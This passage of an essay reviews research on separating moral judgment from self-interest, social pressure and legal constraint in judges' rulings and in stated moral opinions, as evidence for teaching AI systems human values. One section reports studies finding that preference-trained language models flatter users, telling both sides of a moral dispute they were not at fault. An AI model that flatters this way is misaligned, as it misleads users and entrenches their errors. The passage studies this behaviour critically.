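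Bailey and Maltzman studied three doctrines: following precedent, deferring to the elected legislature, and reading the constitutional protection of free speech strictly. They found that the law influenced justices considerably, some more than others. This is good evidence against the cynical view that justices only vote for the policies they like.

The separation is only as reliable as the assumption about politicians. Senators have voters and donors to please, and they choose which cases to talk about. If they exaggerate their hostility to a ruling, the law will seem to influence the justices more than it does. Judges can also have more than one reason to follow precedent. Some political scientists argue that trial judges do so only because a higher court might otherwise reverse them and impose a rule they like even less. This is less of a concern for the justices, since no higher court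 can reverse the Supreme Court.

Bailey and Maltzman remove the law's influence on justices' votes, but the remainder is much broader than moral judgment. One justice may oppose the death penalty because he thinks it is wrong to kill prisoners, and another because everyone in his political circle opposes it. If they vote the same way, the method assigns them the same policy views.

### Sentences before an election

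Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, used the timing of elections to look for self-interest. Pennsylvania's trial judges serve ten-year terms and then face a yes-or-no vote with no opponent. Huber and Gordon calculated how far into her term each judge was when she imposed each of 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, robbery and rape in the 1990s.

They expected judges to give longer sentences as their elections approached. Voters know almost nothing about their judges, but they may hear about a criminal who left prison early and attacked someone. They seldom hear about a prisoner who was held too long, because nearly every prisoner claims to have been. A single case can end a judge's career. A Chicago judge lost an election in 1986 after acquitting a man accused of attacking a police officer.

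Huber and Gordon adjusted for the state's sentencing guidelines, the type of crime, the defendant's age, sex and race, and whether he had pleaded guilty. Legal minimums and maximums aside, judges about to face the voters chose sentences 2.9 to 4.3 months longer than judges at the start of a term, depending on the other adjustments. The median sentence was only about a year. Across all the cases, the researchers attribute 1,818 to 2,705 years of prison to approaching elections.

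The estimate of 2.9 months comes from comparing each judge with herself at other times. Her convictions can't easily explain it, because her views about robbery are unlikely to follow a ten-year cycle. Judges in the same county also face the voters in different years, so a crime wave or a change in the public mood can't explain the pattern. Neither can the ambitions of prosecutors, who serve four-year terms. When Huber and Gordon allowed for years on the bench, since judges might get stricter with experience, the effect shrank to between 1.5 and 2.4 months.

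A judge could reply that she acts on principle, because a public servant should give the public the sentences it wants. But that principle would apply equally in every year of her term. It is also doubtful that the public wants harsher sentences. Huber and Gordon cite an experiment in which almost everyone who read a newspaper report of a sentence wanted a harsher one, while far fewer of those who read a detailed account of the court proceedings thought the sentence too lenient.

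The direction of the effect is less certain than its existence. Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, also used Pennsylvania sentencing data, but found that judges with a record of severe sentences became more lenient before elections, while those with a lenient record became more severe. Huber and Gordon, by contrast, estimated that even the strictest judges added about two and a half months to their sentences. An AI system that tried to remove the influence of elections from a strict judge's record would therefore adjust the sentences upward or downward depending on which study it relied on.

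Even a correct adjustment for the election effect would not isolate the judge's moral views. A sentence she gives in the first month of her term still reflects the guidelines, a bargain between the lawyers, and her feelings about the defendant. When Huber and Gordon compared sentences by the same judge, non-white defendants got about 2.7 months more than white defendants in otherwise similar cases. They call such racial differences disturbing evidence of sentencing disparity. An AI system that treated everything except the election effect as moral judgment would count this disparity as part of the judges' moral views.

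### Panels that agree

Panels of three judges decide most cases in the US federal courts of appeals, and the judges rarely disagree in public. Fischman (2011), in *Estimating Preferences of Circuit Judges*, studied appeals by people who had been refused asylum. The judges were unanimous in 95 percent of the cases, yet Fischman estimates that a different panel could have decided about half of them the other way.

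Fischman's explanation is that judges dislike dissent. *Decision-Making Under a Norm of Consensus* (Fischman 2007), an earlier draft of this work, describes the model in detail and fits it to 1,892 asylum appeals on the US west coast between 1992 and 2000. Each judge has a position on a scale of sympathy for asylum seekers, and each case has a threshold on the same scale. A judge wants to grant asylum if her position is above the threshold, and the further she is from it, the more she minds voting against her preference. But the estimated penalty is 1.71 units for dissenting and 1.36 for having a colleague dissent from her. These penalties are large, since the median Democratic and median Republican appointees are only 0.85 apart.

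Suppose one judge wants to grant asylum and the other two want to refuse it. The table shows three ways the case could go.

| How much the one judge minds a refusal | How much the two others mind a grant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.5 and 2.0 | Unanimous refusal |
| 2.0 | 0.5 and 1.0 | Unanimous grant |
| 2.0 | 1.5 and 2.0 | Refusal, with one dissent |

If the strength of the judge's objection to a refusal is only 1.0, she gives in, because she would mind dissenting more. At 2.0, she is willing to dissent, and her two colleagues then give in if they don't care much about the case, even though they outnumber her. The votes show what all three judges think only when neither side gives in.

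Fischman could estimate these costs because a computer assigns the judges at random. Over many cases, each judge therefore gets a similar mix of claims but different colleagues. If a judge votes for asylum more often when she sits with sympathetic colleagues, the difference shows their influence on her.

By the draft's estimates, the three judges agreed from the start in only 49 percent of the asylum cases, and about a fifth of all votes changed during deliberation. When judges compromised, they adopted the outnumbered side's view about a third of the time. One judge, Reinhardt, voted for asylum in 62 percent of cases but would have done so in 92 percent if he had decided alone. Another, Wallace, voted for asylum in 4 percent but would have done so in 1 percent on his own. A system that learned from the votes would greatly underestimate how far apart these two judges were. *Inferring Individual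 Preferences from Group Decisions* (2025) discusses the many courts that keep no record of individual votes, where such a system would have even less information to learn from.

However, the model does not account for persuasion. It cannot distinguish a judge who changes her vote because a colleague has found an important page in the file from one who gives in to avoid a row. Fischman says that reluctance to dissent may also reflect the work of writing a dissenting opinion and the harm that frequent dissents do to the court's authority, as well as social pressure. A judge who keeps quiet to protect the court may be acting on principle.

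The model also implies that judges with stronger views about a case are more willing to dissent. *Ideological Perfectionism*, another study of the federal courts of appeals, finds that the most ideologically extreme judges are the least likely to dissent, and that their votes match their predicted ideology the least. If that is right, Fischman's correction is least reliable for the judges with the most distinctive views.

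A judge's position on the scale reflects more than a moral view. A belief that rich countries owe refuge to people in danger can raise it, but so can loyalty to a party, an impression that most claimants tell the truth, or a generous reading of the law, which requires a "well-founded fear of persecution" without defining how well founded the fear must be.

Fischman's draft also covers 977 appeals about sex discrimination and sexual harassment. In these, unlike in the asylum appeals, something about the individual case tended to move all the judges in the same direction. Fischman suggests that statutes, precedents or the risk of reversal may constrain the judges. That is plausible, but shared moral views would produce the same pattern. If all three judges think a manager who demands sex in return for a promotion has done something terrible, they will agree regardless of precedent.

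### What a defendant's face adds

The researchers in these studies tested influences they already suspected, but machine learning can also find influences that nobody had thought of. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained an algorithm to predict whether judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, would jail defendants before trial or let them wait at home. Using only the pixels of the defendant's mug shot, the algorithm accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in whom the judges jailed.

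A photograph alone captures up to half of what an algorithm can predict about judges' decisions. Much of what judges do cannot be predicted from the available records, so this does not mean that the face decides half of all cases. According to *Algorithmic Behavioral Science*, an earlier version of the paper, the photograph remained highly predictive after the researchers allowed for race, skin colour and other demographic facts.

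Ludwig and Mullainathan then had people compare faces to put the algorithm's findings into words. Judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well groomed or had fuller, heavier faces. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that even experts had not known about these features.

This influence is hard to classify as morality, self-interest, social pressure or legal interpretation. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues explain in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that, by law, the decision depends on what the judge thinks the defendant would do if released. A judge who jails a scruffy man may sincerely think he is more likely to flee. If she is wrong, she has made a bad forecast, not a moral or selfish judgment. Kleinberg and colleagues found signs of this in their study of bail decisions, where judges seemed to treat noise as useful information. A man who looks scruffy in his photograph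 may also have behaved badly in court, which the judge would have seen but the algorithm would not.

Few judges would defend jailing someone for his haircut. An observer who knew this could discount a haircut's influence on their decisions without taking any moral position of his own, since he would be applying a standard the judges accept. But he would have learned that standard from what judges say rather than from their decisions about whom to jail.

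### Looking for moral reasoning in opinions

*Automated Classification of Modes of Moral Reasoning in Judicial Decisions*, by Mainali, Meier and colleagues including the economists Elliott Ash and Daniel Chen, describes a program that classifies the moral reasoning in judges' written opinions. The program was trained to tell consequentialist arguments, which appeal to results, from deontological ones, which appeal to duties.

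They trained the program on 25 articles from an online philosophy archive, 14 labelled as applied consequentialism and 11 as applied deontology. They cut each set into 100 pieces, and the program learned which words and short phrases were typical of each set. It then classified unseen pieces with more than 90 percent accuracy. But with so few articles, most of the unseen pieces came from articles that had also supplied training pieces, so the program could have done well by recognising a topic or a philosopher's favourite words. The researchers removed some of these clues by hand, such as "fetus" and the words of a university's download watermark.

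They then applied the program to opinions of the federal courts of appeals from 1883 to 2013. Among the paragraphs it most confidently classified as deontological, one is about antidumping duties, which are taxes on imports, and another is about an insurer's duty to defend its customers in court. The paragraphs it most confidently classified as consequentialist are about how the rules of bankruptcy procedure fit together, what "code" means in a patent, and which job codes a company gave its employees. None of these is an argument about good and bad results. For the third category, text with neither kind of reasoning, the researchers trained the program on other philosophy articles, so its training data included no ordinary legal prose.

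Consequentialist reasoning rose sharply in the 1930s, by the program's count. Mainali and colleagues suggest that the hardships of the Depression may have made judges care more about outcomes, or that judges had absorbed the legal realist movement's idea of law as a means to an end. Another explanation they mention is that more cases began to depend on statutes, which made words like "code" and "rule" more common. Given the sample paragraphs, this last explanation is the most likely. It would also help explain why the program rates 94 percent of opinions on technology law as consequentialist, but only 45 percent of those on wills and estates.

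Somebody could easily build a better classifier today, because a current language model would not label import taxes as moral duties. The classifier would still sort arguments, not motives. A judge who feels sorry for a widow can justify ruling for her by citing the insurer's duty, or by predicting what would happen to the insurance market if insurers could refuse to pay. The two labels also would not separate moral reasoning from legal reasoning, because a statute may require judges to weigh costs and benefits. Such a classifier can show how judges present their decisions, and perhaps how that presentation changes over time. Mainali and colleagues warn against reading more into their results, and note that people often cannot identify how they reached their own conclusions.

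### One appeal, three kinds of judge

Judges' written reasons can be misleading. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn's 2016 paper, *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, reports an experiment in which US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The researchers independently varied whether the case materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The defendant's personal characteristics had a large effect on the judges' decisions, while precedent had no detectable effect. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

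Someone who read only those opinions would have got the causes of the decisions almost backwards. Spamann and Klöhn could see the real pattern only because they gave different judges different versions of the same case, which rarely happens in court.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not. Students in the original experiment had behaved in much the same way. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to decide more like the judges, but did not succeed.

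The experiment involved only 31 judges by Posner and Saran's count, or about eight for each version of the case, and no real defendant faced prison. The precedent was also weak, so its lack of visible effect on so few judges does not prove that judges ignore precedent. Bailey and Maltzman's results suggest that Supreme Court justices do take precedent into account.

It is also unclear whether the judges' sympathy was a moral judgment. Perhaps they thought a decent man deserved mercy, which would be a moral view even if it had no place in an appeal on a point of law. Or they may just have liked him better. To find out, a researcher could vary features that seem morally relevant, such as remorse, separately from those that do not, such as good manners.

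GPT-4o followed the law more closely than the human judges did, and Posner and Saran ask whether this made it a better judge or a worse one. They think the answer depends less on progress in AI than on old disputes in legal philosophy. Norton and Rapoport (2025), in *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, cite their argument that the human judges' apparent weakness is a strength because it allows them to depart from rules. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) conclude that AI should support human judges rather than replicate everything they do. This may be good policy, but it assumes that the judges departed from the rules for good reasons, and the influence of a defendant's face on bail decisions suggests that judges' reasons are sometimes bad.

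In 2026, Posner and Saran tested a later model, GPT-5, in *Silicon Formalism*, repeating an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Spamann. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the case, in which a passenger sues the friend whose car he was riding in when it crashed. Versions of the case differed in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law supplied a rule or a standard. A rule, like a speed limit, gives a definite answer, while a standard, like reasonable care, leaves room for judgment. GPT-5 got the law right every time, unlike the 61 federal judges in the comparison.

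Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, but they accept that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion the standard gives her. If so, their scoring counts her moral judgment as an error. A system might score perfectly because it has no moral views about the crash, or because it has them and keeps them out of its rulings.

Language models may also be less consistent than these experiments suggest. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, found that models' interpretations of legal texts changed with the format of the question and differed from people's. A model that appears to follow the law strictly in one simulated case may interpret the same legal text differently when someone rephrases the question.

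### Models of judges and models of opinions

Valvoda and colleagues argue that because many legal datasets consist of judgments, and machine-learning models imitate their training data, a model trained on such a dataset is a model of judges. This is a problem because judges also help make the law in common law countries such as England and the United States, where their rulings bind later courts. They say that making law requires controversial moral and political decisions, which the language models of the time were far from able to make. Models have improved greatly since then, but a record of past rulings still does not determine when a court should abandon one of them.

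The data also leave out much of what the lawyers did. A judge can rule only on the claims that lawyers bring. If a tenant loses because her lawyer never mentioned the broken boiler, a model trained on the judgment could learn that broken boilers don't matter. Valvoda and colleagues therefore want researchers to pay more attention to lawyers and their arguments.

Predicting judges' decisions does not require understanding their reasons. Valvoda and colleagues describe a model that predicted US Supreme Court outcomes with 70 percent accuracy from details such as the date, the judges' names and the lower court's decision. It used no legal text, so it had no legal or moral arguments to learn from.

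The war crimes experiment suggests that Valvoda and colleagues' phrase "models of judges" covers two different kinds of model. A model trained on outcomes will pick up judges' sympathies, their worries about elections and their habit of giving way to colleagues, while a model trained on written opinions will learn how judges explain themselves. GPT-4o was presumably trained on many opinions in which judges discuss precedent and very few in which they admit to liking a defendant, which may be why precedent affected its decisions so much. This might also explain why it resembled the students, who had read plenty of opinions but had never had to decide a case. Posner and Saran's experiment did not test this explanation.

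Judicial opinions leave out both moral convictions and prejudices, because neither counts as law. A judge who thinks a drug law is cruel may look for a technical ground to acquit and write ten pages about the search warrant without mentioning cruelty. Suppose we treated anything that affects her rulings, but that she would never mention in an opinion, as a bias rather than one of her real values. That would rule out influences such as a defendant's haircut or the date of an election, but it would also rule out her conviction that the law is cruel.

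### Whether the remainder is moral

Nobody has removed all these influences from the record of a single judge. Bailey and Maltzman studied the Supreme Court, Huber and Gordon studied trial courts in one state, and Fischman studied federal appeals. Researchers can quite safely assume that a judge's convictions do not follow the electoral calendar, but less safely that senators say what they really want, or that judges on a panel pressure each other without ever changing each other's minds.

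An observer could avoid some of these corrections by choosing the right court to study. Federal trial judges in the United States hold office for life and usually sit alone, so their sentences do not reflect fear of voters or the wish to agree with a panel. Within the range the law allows, they largely choose the sentence themselves. This is roughly where Dworkin thought justification has to take over from fit, so it is a sensible place to look for moral judgment.

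Even there, the remainder would include political loyalties, reactions to a defendant's face and manner, and guesses about who will reoffend, so "personal leaning" would describe it more accurately than "moral judgment". Davis's robot judge would have to separate the moral judgments from the rest, and none of these studies shows how.

More varied cases could narrow down the motives behind a judge's sentences. For example, a judge who thinks that prison should not separate children from their parents would probably give shorter sentences to mothers and fathers of young children, including those she dislikes. If she does so only for well-groomed parents, concern for children is probably not her main reason.

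## Are stated moral judgments cleaner evidence than choices?

A judge who thinks a drug law is cruel may never write that in an opinion, but she might say it to a researcher who asked her. Asking is also much quicker than comparing the sentences she gives across elections, colleagues and defendants. But her answer is better evidence of her moral judgment only if self-interest and social pressure affect what people say is right less than they affect what people do. Experiments show that both influence people's answers too, and that the answers change with the wording of the question.

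### A fair settlement

In the early 1990s, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues began a series of experiments in which students negotiated over a lawsuit. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the procedure. A motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Two students, one on each side, read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had the same file. Before negotiating, each wrote down what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement and guessed what a Texas judge had awarded after reading the file. They then had half an hour to agree. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, and if they never agreed, the driver paid the judge's award of $30,560. Each $10,000 in the game was worth $1 in real money.

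Participants asked for a neutral view still favored their own side. In the first version of the experiment, from 1993, students playing the motorcyclist named a fair settlement that was on average $17,709 higher than students playing the driver did, even though roles were assigned at random.

Bluffing is an unlikely explanation. *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo, 2014) describes a 1995 version in which the researchers told students that the other side would not see their answers, and paid a bonus to anyone whose guess came within $5,000 of the judge's award. The guesses still favoured the student's own side. Inflating a guess would have risked a likely bonus, so most students probably believed what they wrote.

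The 1995 version also varied when the students learned which side they were on. Some knew before they read the file, while others found out after they had read it and written down their two figures. The students who knew from the start disagreed more about what was fair, and 28 percent of their negotiations failed, compared with 6 percent in the other group. Every student knew their side by the time the bargaining began, so the trouble came mostly from reading the evidence with a stake in mind, rather than from simply having one.

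*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. This fits an earlier finding, in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), that negotiators remembered more of the facts that helped their own side.

The effect may be smaller than these studies suggest. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Students who knew their side early again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and one statistical analysis favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success. In their data, how students weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing their side early.

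### Why averaging the two sides is not enough

A designer who asks both sides and takes the middle might not cancel out this bias. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an older experiment by Messick and Sentis that shows why. Participants imagined that one person had worked 7 hours for $25 and another had worked 10 hours, and said what the second person should get. Those who imagined having worked the 10 hours said $35.24 on average, while those who imagined having worked the 7 hours said $30.29.

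The midpoint, $32.77, would be the unbiased answer only if self-interest had moved both groups equally far from it. Equal hourly pay would give the longer worker $35.71, almost exactly what the 10-hour group asked for, so somebody who believes in it would conclude that nearly all the bias was in the other group. Somebody who believes that both people should get $25 would conclude that both groups favoured the longer worker, the 10-hour group more so. The difference between the groups shows that self-interest affected the answers, but not which group's answers it affected more.

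*Blind Spots* (Konow, 2005) describes a similar study by the same researchers in which people seemed to choose whichever principle suited them. Those who imagined working the shorter hours were more than twice as likely to favour equal pay for both workers. Each could defend that answer with a respectable moral principle, so reading their reasons would not have exposed the bias.

### Correcting the bias

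Babcock and her colleagues reduced the bias in predictions by having negotiators list the weaknesses in their own case. They had 98 business students negotiate the motorcycle case and asked half of them to make the list first. Without the list, the two sides' predictions of the judge's award differed by $21,783 on average, and 35 percent of pairs failed to settle. With the list, the difference fell to $4,676, and 4 percent of pairs failed to settle.

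But a prediction about what a judge will award is a factual claim, not a moral judgment. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, tried the same exercise of listing the weaknesses in one's own case with 468 American law students who were acting as lawyers for one side. It reduced the bias in their predictions but not in their views of a fair settlement. A student who lists the weaknesses in her case can see why a judge might award less and still think her client deserves the money. Telling people about the bias doesn't help much either, since most assume it affects only others.

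The timing of the question seems to matter more than warnings. Konow reanalysed nine experiments with real money at stake and concluded that views of justice lose their bias when people learn the relevant facts while detached from their own interests. The students who read the file before learning their side were in this position. They had a practical version of Rawls's veil of ignorance, because they did not have to imagine not knowing their place in the dispute.

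Outside a laboratory, people usually learn the facts of a dispute and their own stake in it at the same time. An AI developer could ask bystanders instead, but bystanders can still sympathize with one side. In one comparison that Konow cites, business executives and members of the public judged whether prices and wages were fair. The two groups' answers differed significantly on 82 percent of the questions, and in each of those cases the executives judged the firm more favorably, even though none of the firms was their own.

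### Saying the acceptable thing

People also give answers they do not believe. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and his *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) describes how it can sustain itself. People who expect disapproval for their real opinion express a safer one. Others take it as sincere and conclude that dissent is even rarer than they thought.

Suppose 50 of the 100 residents of a street privately think people have a duty to give to charity collectors. All 50 say so when a neighbour asks, and so do 30 of the others, who don't want to seem mean. An observer who counts stated opinions will find 80 percent support for the duty, but more than a third of those supporters won't mean it. The remaining 20 will think they are a small minority, although half the street shares their view, and some may start hiding their view too.

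Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin measured a gap of this kind in *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020). Shortly before the 2016 US presidential election, they offered people in strongly Republican states a cash reward for authorising a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. Among people who believed their answer was anonymous, 54 percent agreed, compared with 34 percent of those who thought a researcher might contact them about it. The reward was the same for both groups, so it may have raised both figures but does not explain the difference between them.

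The researchers told another group that Donald Trump was certain to win their state. In that group, people were about as willing to authorise the donation when someone might find out as when nobody would. They had learned that their neighbours probably agreed with them, but had heard no new argument about immigration. This is what Kuran's account predicts, so a survey can record a sudden change in moral opinion when people have only changed their minds about what they can safely say.

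Anonymous surveys reduce this problem, but language models learn much of what they know about morality from text that people wrote for others to read. Methods that draw moral judgments from a model's general knowledge, such as the coherence search, therefore rely on what people were willing to publish. Kuran adds that people who hide an opinion also hide their reasons for it, so a model trained on their writing may lack the arguments for an unpopular view as well as evidence of how many people hold it.

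### Approving of a sacrifice and making one

Some survey answers separate moral judgment from self-interest quite well. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan asked Americans about self-driving cars that might have to kill their own passengers to save pedestrians. In the first of six surveys, 76 percent thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But respondents preferred that their own car protect its passengers at all costs. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 21 on a scale of 0 to 100 if a law required such cars to sacrifice passengers, compared with 59 without such a law.

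This study is often cited as evidence of hypocrisy, but it also supports the use of stated judgments. Respondents said what it would be right for a car to do, then admitted that they did not want to buy one that would do it. A system that learned only from car sales would conclude that drivers see nothing wrong with killing ten pedestrians to save themselves, but if it also asked them, it would learn that most think this is wrong.

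Their approval may not be purely moral, though. Everybody is a pedestrian sometimes, and a selfish pedestrian would want other people's cars to sacrifice their passengers. To separate moral approval from self-interest, a researcher could ask about cars in a country the respondent will never visit.

Konow reports that in Forsythe and colleagues' dictator game, students who divided an imaginary $5 with a stranger kept 61.7 percent on average, while those who divided a real $5 kept 77.8 percent. The share who split the money equally was 48 percent with imaginary money and about 20 percent with real money. Raising the real amount to $10 made no significant difference.

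Konow argues from other studies that people consider an equal split fair in this situation, because nothing distinguishes one player's claim from the other's. If so, students think they should leave the stranger 50 percent, say they would leave 38 percent, and actually leave 22 percent. What they say they would do is therefore a poor measure of both their moral judgment and their behaviour. Researchers who want moral judgments should ask people what is right, not what they would do.

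Hypothetical answers do not always make people look better than they are. Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets compared an imagined dilemma with an apparently real one in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018). Participants saw two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. A machine was about to give the five a painful shock unless the participant pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. Participants did not know the machine was fake. Of those facing the cages, 84 percent pressed the button, while 66 percent of those who only read about the situation said they would.

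Participants had also answered standard written dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Their answers did not predict whether they pressed the button, though they did predict some of what people thought and felt while deciding. Someone who trained an AI system on the written answers would have learned little about how these people act when they think animals will suffer.

It is less clear which response was closer to their moral views. Seeing five live mice may have made the participants appreciate what was at stake, so that their choice reflected a better-informed judgment, or they may have pressed the button because a machine was counting down and they panicked. Asking them afterwards whether they had done the right thing would help to distinguish these explanations, although people tend to defend what they have just done.

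### A different question gets a different answer

Even honest, disinterested people may not answer the question a designer has in mind. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Aparna Balagopalan, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues studied how people label examples of rule-breaking. For instance, one group looked at photographs of dogs and said whether they had certain features, such as looking aggressive. Another group read a housing rule that banned dogs with those features and said whether each dog broke it. If a rule only bans certain features, the two sets of labels should match.

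Factual labels and direct judgments about rule-breaking did not match for any of the four kinds of material in the study, which were clothes, meals, dogs and online comments. People who labelled features found more apparent violations than people who applied the rule. The average difference was about 8 percentage points for a dress code and 20 for the dogs. Models trained on the factual labels therefore judged more harshly than people who knew they were judging. People may be more reluctant to tick "breaks the rule" than "looks aggressive" for a photograph of a dog because they are thinking about somebody losing a pet.

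Neither label is a moral judgment. The second group interpreted a rule, but some of them may have thought the rule unfair to dogs and been lenient for that reason. Their moral views would then have affected their reading of the rule. To separate the two, a developer would have to ask people both whether the dog broke the rule and whether the owner should have to give it up.

Moral verdicts also depend on whose conduct people are judging. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave each of 1,002 American adults one of four versions of a story about a runaway mine train carrying four miners. Someone at the scene can divert the train onto a side track, where it will kill one miner instead of four.

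| Whose conduct participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot that company engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming it to do so | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants' judgments of the repairman and the robot did not differ significantly. But fewer participants approved once the story mentioned the engineers, even though they must have known that someone had programmed the robot in the second version too. The evidence is strongest on whether the train should be diverted, where approval was 10 points lower for the programmed robot and 13 points lower for the engineers than for the robot alone. Several of the other differences are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance or fall short of it.

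Chen and Xie suggest two reasons why this may be more than a framing effect that a system should ignore. Engineers who program a robot to sacrifice one person are setting a standing policy rather than making a tragic exception, and some people may object more to the policy than to the single act. Others may object to letting a machine make such a decision at all. This second objection appeared in 12.4 percent of participants' written explanations about the programmed robot and 7.6 percent of those about the robot alone, according to a language model's classification. Either objection would be a moral reason to judge the cases differently.

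An AI developer is in the position of the engineers in the last row, but most collections of moral judgments are about what people do to each other. Even if their labels are accurate, they may not apply to decisions about how to program a machine.

Judgments about what is permissible also differ from judgments about what should be done. Of the 333 participants who thought it impermissible to divert the train, 89 said that it should be diverted anyway. Chen and Xie think that these people may have felt that saving four lives outweighed a prohibition on killing without cancelling it. A dataset would need both answers to record the prohibition and the verdict about what to do.

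### Learning to flatter

Developers who use RLHF collect a different kind of statement from these, because they only ask people which of two answers they prefer. In a conversation about a quarrel, a person may prefer the answer that takes their side, just as the students playing the motorcyclist preferred a generous settlement.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people and the reward models trained on their choices were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. Training on such preferences rewards a model for agreeing with the user.

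*ELEPHANT* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, tested 11 language models for flattery in moral disputes. The researchers gave each model both sides of conflicts between two people, each side in a separate conversation. In 48 percent of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person they had wronged that they were not in the wrong. The researchers also examined preference datasets used to train models and found that they reward this sort of answer. Newer models may flatter less, but one would expect a system that learned from approval to tell both sides what they want to hear.

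This fault is easy to miss in a test that presents only one side. A model might give the householder a plausible reason why she owed the collector nothing, and give the collector an equally plausible reason why she owed something. Each would probably rate the conversation highly. Cheng and another group of colleagues found that people who discussed their own conflicts with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet thought its answers were better. If developers then train the next model on those people's moral judgments, the judgments will reflect some of the first model's flattery.

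### Who gets the kidney

Comparing language models with people on the same dilemmas shows what else is lost between people's judgments and a machine's. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on questions from earlier studies in which people decided which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as age, drinking before diagnosis and number of dependents.

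When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with the human majority, which favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. They agreed less when the number of dependents differed. People tended to favour the patient with more, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer.

The differences grew when features conflicted. In one set of 28 comparisons, people generally put age ahead of drinking, but might still choose an older patient over a younger heavy drinker who had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. So a model can agree with people about each feature on its own and still disagree about who should get the kidney.

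Even in people, these judgments reflect more than moral views. Someone who favours the lighter drinker may think that heavy drinkers deserve less help, or may expect the kidney to last longer in a healthier body. The first reason is purely moral, while the second combines a medical prediction with the moral view that a kidney should do as much good as possible. If a new drug protected transplanted kidneys from alcohol, only people with the second reason would have grounds to change their answer. The study compares people's choices but not their reasons, so a model could match every choice and still be wrong about what people would say after the drug arrived.

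People also disagreed with each other much more than the models varied. Across 14 scenarios, 17 percent of human answers went against the human majority. When the researchers gave each model the scenarios 60 times, the models departed from their usual answers 0.2 to 6 percent of the time. This comparison needs care because disagreement among many people is different from doubt in one person, and it would not be strange for a single adviser to always give the same answer. But a hospital that consulted one model would not learn from it that a sixth of the public might object.

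Doubt was easier to see when the researchers added the option of flipping a coin. People used it fairly often, and the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" changed little for most models. In *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), Hosseini suggests that people may express indecision because they don't want to accept agency. Some coin flips would then be a way to avoid responsibility, like the choices of the dictators who preferred not to know what their decisions would do. Other people may flip a coin on the moral principle that two patients with equal claims should have equal chances, but their coin flips look the same in the data.

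Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. With training, the best of these models, Qwen-3-14B, improved from predicting 58 percent of the same people's new decisions to predicting 77 percent. A decision tree, a simple program that checks the patients' features one by one, did about as well, at 78 percent. The language model's broad knowledge of human morality apparently gave it no advantage in predicting these choices.

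When a coin flip was allowed, the trained models learned to choose it, but mostly in the wrong cases. They missed more than three-quarters of the cases where people had flipped a coin. This may be partly because the question included no information about whose decision the models were predicting. If people flipped a coin a quarter of the time, each for private reasons, a model that chose the coin flip equally often but at random would also miss three-quarters of their coin flips.

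### Using answers and choices together

A stated judgment can fill a gap that the householder's behaviour leaves open, which is how the total value R of giving divides into a moral part M and a part N for everything else. Suppose she says how strongly she feels that she ought to give, on the same scale, and that her answer S is off by some error e:

R = M + N and S = M + e

The observer can now estimate the other motives by subtraction:

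R − S = N − e

If the error is zero, this solves the problem. Otherwise, the whole error ends up in the estimate of her other motives. Suppose R is 2, of which 1.5 comes from conviction and 0.5 from the wish for a good name. If she exaggerates her conviction and reports 3, the observer will calculate her other motives as 2 − 3 = −1. He will think she gives despite being reluctant to part with money, when she gives partly to earn a good name.

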